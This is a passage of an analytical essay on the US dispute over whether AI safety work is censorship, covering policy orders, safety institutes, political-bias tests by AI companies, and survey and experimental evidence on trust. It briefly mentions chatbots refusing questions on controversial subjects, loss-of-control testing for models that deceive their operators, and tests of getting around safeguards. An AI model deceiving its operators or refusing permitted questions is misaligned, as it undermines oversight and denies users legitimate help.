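Marc Andreessen's essay added to the confusion by saying that people worried about killer AI spoke of "safety", while people worried about social harms spoke of "alignment". Most researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended, which is central to keeping control of it. A reader who relied on his essay could mistake a laboratory's alignment researchers for staff who police speech. He rejected fears of losing control for a different reason, that software has no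 desires of its own. But he also grouped the two subjects together. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the list of bad ideas in his October manifesto, which includes both "existential risk" and "trust and safety". In a later interview, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he called AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than social media censorship.

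Greg Lukianoff, who runs the free-speech organisation FIRE, made a more careful version of this argument at the congressional hearing where Jim Jordan attacked the Track F tools. Lukianoff (2024), in *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, warned that a few people might decide, in the name of "safety" or "alignment", which ideas and "even questions" were permitted. He was concerned about knowledge as well as opinion. People find out what is true by testing claims, including wrong ones, and he thought AI could speed this up if many competing developers were free to build it.

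Lukianoff thought a government monopoly on advanced AI was less likely than a small group of approved companies whose products shared the same biases. He said some chatbots already refused questions on controversial subjects. He proposed competition as the remedy, so his argument is a stronger objection to licensing and heavy compliance costs than to testing for dangerous abilities. Democrats at the hearing also feared government pressure on technology, but from a second Trump administration. The R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government* describes both sides' worries.

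Two weeks later, Google's Gemini gave critics the example Andreessen had lacked when it produced racially diverse images of Vikings, popes and the American founders. It did so because Google had tuned it to show a range of people without excluding cases where that made no sense. Google apologised and suspended the feature. The episode showed that a developer's social aims can make a model less accurate, though no government body had asked for the tuning.

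### The House report of December 2024

*Censorship's Next Frontier*, which the staff of Jordan's committee published on 18 December 2024, used the warnings to make a case against the Biden administration. It began by repeating two of the committee's earlier accusations, that officials had used the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) to police speech and that the National Science Foundation had paid for AI tools to do it faster. *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, by Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, a Republican member of the subcommittee, presents this report and the committee's report on those tools as parts of one story.

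The next step in the accusation concerned the government's access to AI companies. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department also set up the US AI Safety Institute, which tested some models before release, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. If officials counted biased or misleading answers among the harms, they could press companies to change what a model would say. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with its regulators might make those changes without being ordered to. "Safety" would then be a cover for controlling viewpoints, and users would have no deleted posts to complain about because the model would never have written the answers.

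The weakest part of the staff's argument is the precedent of the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), which the evidence in *Hines v. Stamos* later failed to support. The White House's emails to Facebook would have been a stronger precedent.

Biden's order partly supports the staff's next step. It defined "red-teaming", or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, to include a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", which an official could have read broadly. But the order defined the models it covered by their potential to help with weapons or cyberattacks or to evade human control, and the first test results it required concerned dangers of that kind. The institute had no power to stop a release, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary.

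The committee was still looking for direct evidence in March 2025, when Jordan asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about restricting AI output. The report is more persuasive as a warning about what a testing agency could become. A Senate Commerce Committee document gives the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as an example. Congress created CISA with support from both parties to protect national security, but critics say it later policed speech, which in their view shows that giving an agency a narrow remit does little to guarantee it will stay within it.

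House Republicans did not all see AI policy this way. A day before the report came out, a task force led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu published its own 253-page report. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) counts 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in it.

### Different kinds of work under one name

The accusation treats several kinds of work as one. The US institute did little of the work that critics objected to, while the companies did all of it:

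| Kind of work | Typical question | US AI Safety Institute, to mid-2025 | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on political or hateful output | Should a chatbot write a racist joke? | No published tests | Usage rules and training to refuse |
| Bias and fairness | Does it judge the same CV differently under another name? | No published model tests; NIST issued separate guidance | Tests and training |
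| Misinformation | Can people use it to make fake election videos? | Help with NIST guidance on labelling and detecting AI-made media | Election rules, labels on images |
| Catastrophic misuse | Will it help someone make a pathogen or hack a power grid? | Most of its work | Tests before release, filters |
| Loss of control | Does it deceive its operators? | Tests of related abilities, such as AI research | Alignment research, monitoring |

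According to NIST, the institute's work included draft guidelines for preventing misuse of powerful models and a joint test with its British counterpart of a model before release. The first joint test, of an Anthropic model in late 2024, covered biology, hacking, software development and how easily users could get around the model's safeguards.

The British institute had gone further into social questions. In an early case study in 2024, it examined bias in the career advice that models gave to young people. Critics therefore had slightly better grounds for suspicion in Britain than in the United States, where most of the accusations came from.

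AI companies themselves did some of the blurring between safety work and content moderation. Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks tracked persuasion alongside biological weapons and hacking. A company can reasonably worry about a model that manipulates millions of people, but judging that risk brings it close to deciding which messages are dangerous.

The techniques that companies use to prevent misuse also give them the means to censor. Developers can train a model to refuse a request for nerve gas instructions in much the same way as a request for a joke about a politician, and a filter that recognises one can be retrained to recognise the other. But people of all political views agree that chatbots should not explain how to make nerve gas, while they disagree about the jokes. Neutrality depends on which requests are forbidden and who decides.

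### What the governments changed

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order and issued his order on federal censorship. Three days later he signed a new AI order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", orders a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and requires an action plan within 180 days. It does not mention safety testing, catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

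In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change. The change mainly ruled out work on bias and free speech, which had been a small part of what the institute did.

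In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CIO Dive quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". His statement gave no example of the institute censoring anything.

According to NIST (2025), CAISI would be industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the center would pay more attention to the potential of commercial systems but continue evaluating their safety and vulnerabilities. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. MacKenzie's description fits the facts better than Lutnick's, since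 hacking, biology and chemical weapons stayed on the list of things to test.

The AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, distinguished between kinds of AI safety work more clearly than the critics had. It called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to find and reduce risks. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI had listed twelve risks, including threats to "information integrity" and help with chemical and biological weapons. The plan left the weapons risk in place. It also called for CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, and for more research on interpreting and controlling AI systems.

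An AI company can still study misinformation under this policy, and the framework was never binding. But organisations are less likely to look for a risk that is no longer on a common checklist, and the misinformation entry covered fraud and foreign propaganda as well as disputed political claims.

The government continued to judge what models say about politics. The plan asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and in September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as American models did. There are good reasons to check whether a foreign state has shaped a popular chatbot, but this check required government employees to decide which narratives were misleading. The old institute's published model tests had not required such judgments.

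### A neutrality rule for government purchases

On the day the Action Plan was released, Trump signed an order that set political conditions for AI systems sold to the government. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets two principles for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. "Truth-seeking" requires them to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to slant answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

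Under that last exception, a vendor can comply by disclosing the instructions it gives its model, so the rule is partly about openness. The order also says the government should be hesitant to regulate private AI products, and it applies only to what agencies buy. A vendor that breaks its contract and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

In December, White House budget director Vought (2025) issued detailed guidance for carrying out the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* told agencies to obtain a vendor's usage policy, a summary of its model's training and test results, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies that want more can ask what a model's filters block, whether the company changed it to satisfy a foreign regulator, and how it performed on tests for political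 bias. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years. Its version of the neutrality principle is more neutral than the order's because it leaves out the words "such as DEI".

The main objection is that a rule against ideology requires someone to decide what counts as ideology. The order's account of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which some people regard as dogma and others as subjects of research. An official who marks down a model for mentioning systemic racism is judging a viewpoint, as is one who marks it down for denying that such racism exists. The disclosure route softens this, because a vendor can keep its approach if it discloses it. But the agency also awards contracts, and a company that wants them can guess which answers would cause trouble. The House staff had made the same argument about Biden's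 officials and "safety".

Supporters can reply that buyers are entitled to specify what they buy. The government has more freedom to choose its own software than to control what a company sells to the public. This is a good answer for a system that drafts agency reports, but a weaker one if a company uses one model for all its customers, because a condition on government sales then affects what everyone else reads.

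In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might be deceptive business practices. Bailey was now pressing companies over lawful speech himself, though his office had brought *Missouri v. Biden* to stop officials from doing so.

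Critics on the left complained instead that the government was not enforcing its own standard. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, welcomed the principles but objected that vendors test their own products and that complaints about biased answers go to the vendor. Existing contracts need to change only where practicable. Her main example was Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. A coalition that included her organisation had told the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its statements claiming a "white genocide" in South Africa and casting doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Agencies continued to use Grok under an 18-month contract that cost each agency 42 cents.

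Hickok is right that a neutrality rule would not look neutral if it spared a political ally's company. Her claim that language models have no way to determine whether something is factual goes too far, because Grok 3 agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

The dispute over the two senses of neutrality has also reached state law. Colorado passed an act against "algorithmic discrimination", which includes some unequal effects on protected groups. In a December 2025 order, Trump claimed that such a law might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. The order told two federal agencies to override state requirements that companies alter their models, according to Holland & Knight's *Trump's Second-Term Executive Orders (2025–2026)*. Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the Justice Department joined the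 case on xAI's side (Pillsbury, 2026). The disagreement resembles the one inside Facebook over equal effects, but here the administration opposes requiring them.

### How the companies test for political slant

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025. Both companies define bias by how a model treats the user and the subject, not by where the model falls on a left-right scale.

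In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 subjects, with five wordings per subject ranging from hostile liberal through neutral to hostile conservative. Another model graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

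OpenAI found that its models gave nearly neutral answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions and more biased answers to emotionally charged ones. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

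The rate of bias among political answers could be much higher than that last figure, because most questions to ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, a rate of 0.01% across all answers could mean that one political answer in 100 was biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used pairs of requests that differ only in their politics. One might ask for an essay supporting a Democratic health policy and the other for an essay supporting a Republican one. If the model writes three careful paragraphs for the first and a few bullet points for the second, it fails. The test had 1,350 pairs on 150 subjects, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The test also recorded how often a model mentioned opposing views and how often it refused.

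| Model | Pairs handled even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 96% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 89% |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic's test ranked two rival models above its own, which suggests that the company did not design it to favor itself. The gaps between the top four models are too small to mean much. Anthropic also released the test for others to run. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude 92% of the time, while human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time. But agreement between models is weak evidence of fairness, because models learn from similar text and may share blind spots.

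Vought's guidance, published four weeks later, gave prompt pairs as an example of the bias tests that agencies could ask vendors about. Paired prompts suit questions of opinion, where both sides deserve an equally good essay, better than questions of fact. If one user asks for proof that the 2020 election was stolen and another asks for proof that it was fair, a truthful model will answer the second more fully, and a paired test would mark the difference as bias. A company has to leave such pairs out or let accuracy override balance. The order's two principles can therefore conflict, and if one party's supporters ask more questions based on false claims, a truthful model will disappoint them more often.

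In 2025 three outside researchers, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of 24 models' answers to political questions. On most of the questions, people, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The answers seemed less slanted when the researchers told the models to be neutral. These findings give conservatives' complaint some support that the companies' own tests do not, although a perceived slant can come from the facts of a question as well as from a model's bias.

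### AI safety and party in 2026

By 2026, politicians' accusations of censorship no longer predicted their positions on testing powerful models. In May, PBS reported that Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on such tests, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before its release. PPC Land (2026) reported that the delay followed pushback from industry and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

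Trump signed a shorter version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order rules out compulsory licensing. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) called it a fundamental shift from the earlier hands-off approach.

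House staff had warned in 2024 about this kind of arrangement, in which officials test models before the public sees them. These tests cover hacking but not bias or misinformation, which suggests that many Republicans objected more to the subjects of the tests than to testing itself. But the staff's worry about leverage still applies, because companies and officials together choose the trusted partners who get early access, which gives officials a favour to grant or withhold.

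This is hard to check because the Trump administration has kept its framework for testing AI models secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported in August that the framework was ready, and Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it covers models' hacking abilities. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). People who distrusted Biden's voluntary agreements have the same reason to want to read Trump's framework.

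In Congress, members of both parties supported AI safeguards. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, after Republican Marsha Blackburn turned against it. That September, Josh Hawley, a Republican who has long accused platforms of censoring conservatives, introduced a bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit advanced models for government testing, including for loss of control. Pillsbury reported that members of both parties released a draft bill in June 2026 that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws.

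The toughest proposals still come mostly from Democrats. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Democrats Lori Trahan and Adam Schiff lead two of them. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. None has become law.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Musk had bought Twitter partly because he objected to its moderation, so he, at least, could oppose limits on speech and still favour limits on powerful AI. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to stop risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60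 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called this plan "regulatory capture". He had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025, when he also accused it of using regulation in Democratic states to bring in "woke AI". To support the charge of capture, Sacks would have to show that the rules would protect the leading companies from competitors. He would have to point to a requirement about what models may say to show that the rules would impose Anthropic's politics, and the November proposals concern dangerous abilities and the speed of development.

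The charge of capture has some merit. Large companies can afford assessments and outside inspectors more easily than new ones, and a slowdown that everyone observes would help the leaders keep their position. But Amodei's proposals apply to frontier companies, including his own, and the waiting period would delay those with the strongest models most. The loss to smaller developers would depend on where Congress set the threshold.

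## What surveys and experiments show about trust

Mark Zuckerberg blamed fact-checkers for destroying trust when he ended Meta's American fact-checking programme. Another claim is that studies finding more misinformation on the right convinced conservatives that researchers, platforms and, later, AI companies were against them. Surveys can show when the distrust appeared, and experiments can show some of what changes it.

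### Belief in censorship before and after the Election Integrity Partnership

Since 2018 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans how likely social media sites are to "intentionally censor" political opinions that the sites object to. It has also asked whether major technology companies "tend to support the views of" liberals over conservatives, conservatives over liberals, or both equally. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2020) gives the exact wording.

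Pew published three sets of survey results by party, in *Public Attitudes Toward Technology Companies* (2018), *Most Americans Think Social Media Sites Censor Political Viewpoints* (2020) and *Americans’ Views of Technology Companies* (2024). It counts independents who lean towards a party as members of that party. The Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) formed in July 2020, a few weeks after the second survey. By the time of the third survey, critics had been accusing the EIP of censorship for more than a year.

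| | Mid-2018, before the EIP | June 2020, before the EIP | February 2024, after the EIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans who think censorship likely | 85% | 90% | 93% |
| Republicans who think it very likely | 54% | 60% | 66% |
| Democrats who think censorship likely | 62% | 59% | 74% |
| Republicans who say companies favour liberals | 64% | 69% | 71% |
| Democrats who say companies favour conservatives | 16% | 19% | 25% |

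Nearly all of the Republican belief in censorship predates the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), though the dispute over the EIP may have hardened some people's views. The share of Republicans who thought censorship likely was already too high to rise much after 2020, so the share who thought it very likely is a better measure of change. That share rose six points in the two years before the EIP and another six in the nearly four years after.

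Opinion changed more among Democrats after 2020. The share who thought censorship likely rose from 66% in 2022 to 74% in 2024. Few of them can have had the EIP in mind, since its critics accused it of silencing conservatives. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 may explain part of the increase, but Pew did not ask people why they gave their answers. The question also doesn't specify whose views the sites censor, so a Democrat who thinks X hides left-wing posts and a Republican who thinks Facebook hides right-wing ones would give the same answer.

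Republicans also doubted the companies' judgement before the EIP began. In June 2020, three weeks after Twitter attached a fact-checking link to Trump's posts, Pew asked how much confidence people had in social media companies to decide which posts to label as inaccurate or misleading. Half of Republicans had no confidence at all, compared with 11% of Democrats. Among people who approved of labelling politicians' posts, Democrats were still more likely than Republicans to have at least a fair amount of confidence in the companies' choices (56% compared with 42%).

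In June 2026, 69% of Americans said that social media companies had too much power and influence in politics (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). The parties barely differed, with 71% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats holding this view (*Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power*, 2026). In February 2024, the figures were 84% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats.

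The Republican figure fell by 13 points in a little over two years. In that time Trump returned to office and Meta dropped its fact-checkers in the United States, and either could have reassured Republicans. But people may worry about power for reasons other than censorship, so the fall does not prove that Republicans now expect fair treatment.

### Support for restricting false information

In a second series of questions, Pew asks whether the government or technology companies should restrict false information online. Respondents choose between restricting such information, "even if it limits freedom of information", and protecting that freedom even if false information gets published. In 2018, 39% favoured government restrictions and 56% favoured restrictions by companies (infoDOCKET, 2018).

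Democrats' support grew and then fell. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view government restriction of false information online* (2021) put it at 65% for government restrictions and 76% for company restrictions. Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025) gives the later figures by party:

| | 2023 | February–March 2025 |
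|---|---|---|
| Democrats who favour government restrictions | 70% | 58% |
| Republicans who favour government restrictions | 39% | 43% |
| Democrats who favour company restrictions | 81% | 73% |
| Republicans who favour company restrictions | about 47% | 47% |

All of these changes came after the EIP's work in 2020, and the last came after the congressional hearings, Meta's announcement and Trump's order on federal censorship. Republican support did not fall during the most intense period of the dispute. Democrats' views changed more. Pew found that their support for government restrictions was highest under Joe Biden and lowest under Trump, while Republican support fell after Biden took office in 2021. Many people's support for restrictions seems to depend on who would impose them.

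The results also depend on wording. *The Washington Stand*, a conservative Christian news site, reported the 2025 survey under the headline *Online Censorship Losing Public Support* (2025), though Pew had asked about restricting false information without using the word "censorship". Republicans are less united than their politicians' speeches suggest. In an April 2026 poll of registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026), 52% of Republicans worried more about the federal government deciding what is allowed, and 45% about disinformation and fake news.

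### When both parties agree that a headline is false

People might disagree about moderation simply because they disagree about what is true. If so, a method of fact-checking that both sides accepted would end most of the argument. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested this idea by separating three possible causes of the disagreement:

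- **The fact gap.** People are slower to recognise a falsehood that suits their party.
- **Party promotion.** People want to keep a falsehood online because it helps their party, even if they know it is false.
- **The preference gap.** Members of one party want less removal of false content in general, whichever side it helps.

In the summer of 2021 the researchers surveyed 1,120 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each person saw two political headlines, one favorable to each party, from a set of 18 that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated false. One, for example, accused Biden of breaking his own mask mandate hours after signing it. To try to remove the fact gap, the researchers told people that fact-checkers had found each headline false. They then asked whether the company should remove the headline, whether removing it would be censorship, and whether the person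 would report it as harmful.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Would remove a false headline that helps the other party | 75% | 34% |
| Would remove a false headline that helps their own party | 64% | 34% |
| Would report a false headline as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Consider removal to be censorship | 29% | 65% |

The first two rows separate party promotion from the preference gap. Democrats were 11 points less willing to remove a falsehood that helped their own side, which is party promotion, while Republicans treated both kinds of headline alike. The preference gap for headlines that helped the other side was much larger, at 41 points (75% versus 34%).

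Telling people that the headlines were false did not fully remove the fact gap. They still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, and members of both parties did so more often when a headline favored their party. Democrats rated 25% of pro-Democratic headlines and 11% of pro-Republican ones as accurate. Republicans rated 32% of pro-Republican headlines and 21% of pro-Democratic ones as accurate.

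Appel and colleagues therefore checked their result in three ways. They looked only at people who rated the headline inaccurate, and then only at eight headlines that members of both parties rated about equally inaccurate. They also estimated how much of each effect was explained by belief in the headline. Belief explained about 62% of Democrats' reluctance to remove headlines that helped their side, so more than half of their apparent party promotion was probably sincere error. Belief explained very little of the preference gap.

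Even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. This makes it less likely that better fact-finding would restore trust. A politically balanced panel can address the complaint that liberals decide what is false, but not the objection of people who agree that a post is false and still think the company should leave it alone.

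Labels might be more acceptable than removal, and Appel and colleagues suggest looking for agreement on milder measures. But in Pew's 2020 survey, only 34% of Republicans approved of companies labelling ordinary users' posts as inaccurate or misleading. The question did not specify that the posts were false, so this result is not strictly comparable with that of Appel and colleagues.

The preference gap may not be permanent. It could come from moral values, which change slowly, or from what party leaders say. Appel and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Democrats were keener than Republicans to protect free speech, which favours the second explanation. They also suggest that Republicans may support moderation less because they feel it targets them, but they did not test this. Causation could also run the other way, because people who tolerate false posts may keep following accounts that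 publish them and so see more of them. The experiment covered only political headlines that attacked the other party's politicians, and it recorded survey answers rather than reports of real posts.

### Institutions and AI as judges

If Republicans distrust the people who judge posts, they might trust other judges more. The WiseDex team's surveys found that Republicans preferred juries with members of both parties, and AI is another possibility.

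*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) tested people's reactions to particular judgements by asking 1,000 people to rate 21 political headlines for accuracy. One group saw no extra information. A second saw labels from Ground News, a service that classifies the political slant of news coverage, and a third saw the same labels reversed. A fourth saw ChatGPT's assessment of whether the headline was accurate.

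Ground News labels raised headline ratings most among liberals and moderates and had much less effect on conservatives. ChatGPT's assessments had similar effects across political groups. People rated headlines higher when ChatGPT called them accurate and lower when it called them inaccurate, though liberals reacted most strongly to the "inaccurate" verdicts.

The paper's title overstates its results, because the Ground News labels produced the larger average increase in perceived accuracy. The comparison is also uneven, since one type of label describes political slant and the other rates accuracy. The results better support the finding that conservatives discounted the institution's labels more than the chatbot's, which is an advantage for AI as long as people regard it as neutral.

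### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested what happens when people lose that impression. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits make a country poorer. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

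Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group read nothing. Another read that chatbots can have biases, in no particular political direction, and that AI companies try to correct them. The other two read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party's sources. One of these two groups also read about the possible politics of OpenAI's Sam Altman, in a message that showed him with a politician from the opposing party, either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

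On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who had read no message and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who had seen the strongest one. Without a message, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% after the strongest message. People who saw that message wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they were resisting the chatbot and not merely losing interest.

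Accusing ChatGPT of bias made it less persuasive to both Republicans and Democrats. Among participants who read no message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, but the messages closed this gap. Persuasion fell more among Democrats, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The strongest message also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots generally, and reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy.

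Most people in the group that read nothing did not yet have strong opinions about chatbots' politics. Trust in AI may therefore be easier to damage than trust in social media companies, since nearly all Republicans had made up their minds about those companies by 2020. But the effect on trust in chatbots was small, and the researchers measured it only once, right after the conversation. ChatGPT still changed the minds of many people who had just read that it was biased.

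A second experiment found that a chatbot's politics mattered less. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two fact-checking chatbots built from the same OpenAI model. One took a left-wing position and searched left-leaning news outlets, while the other took a right-wing position and searched right-leaning ones. Across two studies, 705 people rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about them, and rated them again.

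In the first study, every participant used both chatbots. Trust rose by 0.93 points on average when a chatbot correctly called a true headline true, and fell by 0.78 when it correctly called a false headline false. For false headlines, the change in trust did not depend on whether people saw the chatbot as close to their own politics. For true headlines that favoured the other side, a chatbot that people saw as politically distant raised their trust less than a moderate one.

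When people chose their own chatbot in the second study, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-wing one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-wing one. Similarly, Republicans on X had mostly asked Grok, while Democrats had mostly asked Perplexity. Yet the first study suggests that people would have learned much the same from the chatbot they didn't choose.

The two experiments are compatible if an explicit accusation of bias does more harm than a slant that people notice for themselves. He et al. showed people a list of each chatbot's typical sources but did not tell them that either chatbot was biased against them. Both chatbots also had to cite professional fact-checkers where possible, which kept them mostly accurate. People may be more willing to change their minds about a headline they have just read than about an economic belief they already hold.

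Trust in the chatbots sometimes misled people. In the first study, when a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict raised it. An AI fact-checker that both parties trust could therefore mislead people in both when it makes mistakes.

### Causes of the distrust

Four plausible explanations for conservatives' distrust are the findings about misinformation, the platforms' disputed decisions, messages from political leaders, and a broader distrust of institutions and experts.

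The timing does not fit well with the idea that research findings caused Republican distrust of platforms. In mid-2018, 85% of Republicans already thought that platforms censored political views. The main studies of who shared fake news in 2016 were published in early 2019, and the test with politically balanced panels was published in late 2024, after Pew's last survey. Earlier research and news reports could have contributed, but few people read academic papers. An indirect effect is more plausible. Facebook's own staff found more false pages on the right, the company acted on some of them, and conservatives saw the results. Politicians also quoted researchers' less tactful sentences at hearings.

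A direct test would show a random group of people a summary of the findings and then ask everyone how fairly they think platforms treat each side. None of these surveys or experiments did that, so they don't test the causal claim. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. A conservative might take the findings as another insult from academics. Or she might learn from them that an even-handed rule can suspend more conservatives than liberals, especially if she read that Republican raters had distrusted the same news sites, and so trust the platforms more.

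Disputed decisions fit the timing better. The accusations over Facebook's Trending Topics came in 2016, and senators confronted Zuckerberg over Diamond and Silk weeks before Pew's first survey. Some of the complaints had merit, so part of the distrust may be a reasonable response to what companies did. But the decisions conservatives resented most, on the Hunter Biden laptop story and Trump's accounts, came after June 2020, when 90% of Republicans already believed platforms censored political views. Those decisions could have strengthened that belief but not spread it much further. Pew's surveys began too late to show how Republicans felt before 2016.

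DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment supports the view that political messages influence people. Because they assigned their accusation at random, they can be confident that it caused the loss of persuasion, and a short text was enough. It is reasonable to expect a larger effect from years of similar accusations by politicians, although the experimental message concerned a chatbot and had no politician's endorsement. Support for restrictions also follows the party in power, which suggests that people take cues from their leaders, or at least judge a power by who holds it. Leaders' influence is hard to measure outside an experiment because they choose their messages partly to suit what their voters already believe.

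General distrust of institutions explains why suspicion of platforms was so widespread from the start. Aaron Smith, who wrote Pew's 2018 study, told Fortune (2018) that Republicans tended to be more sceptical of large institutions, including the news media and universities, and that commentators' attacks on technology companies might also have influenced them. In 2023, 58% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the media, according to Gallup figures cited by Reason (2024). People who distrust newspapers and universities will probably also distrust fact-checkers, who often work for them. But general distrust does not explain why Democrats, who trust the media much more, have also come to suspect platforms of censorship.

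General distrust can also change. *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) reports that trust in information from national news organisations rose from 56% to 62% between September 2025 and September 2026, with increases in both parties, while trust in social media hardly changed. Decisions and political messages explain the distrust of platforms better than the research does, and a broader distrust of institutions probably made Republicans more ready to believe the worst. The surveys cannot show how much each of these causes contributed.
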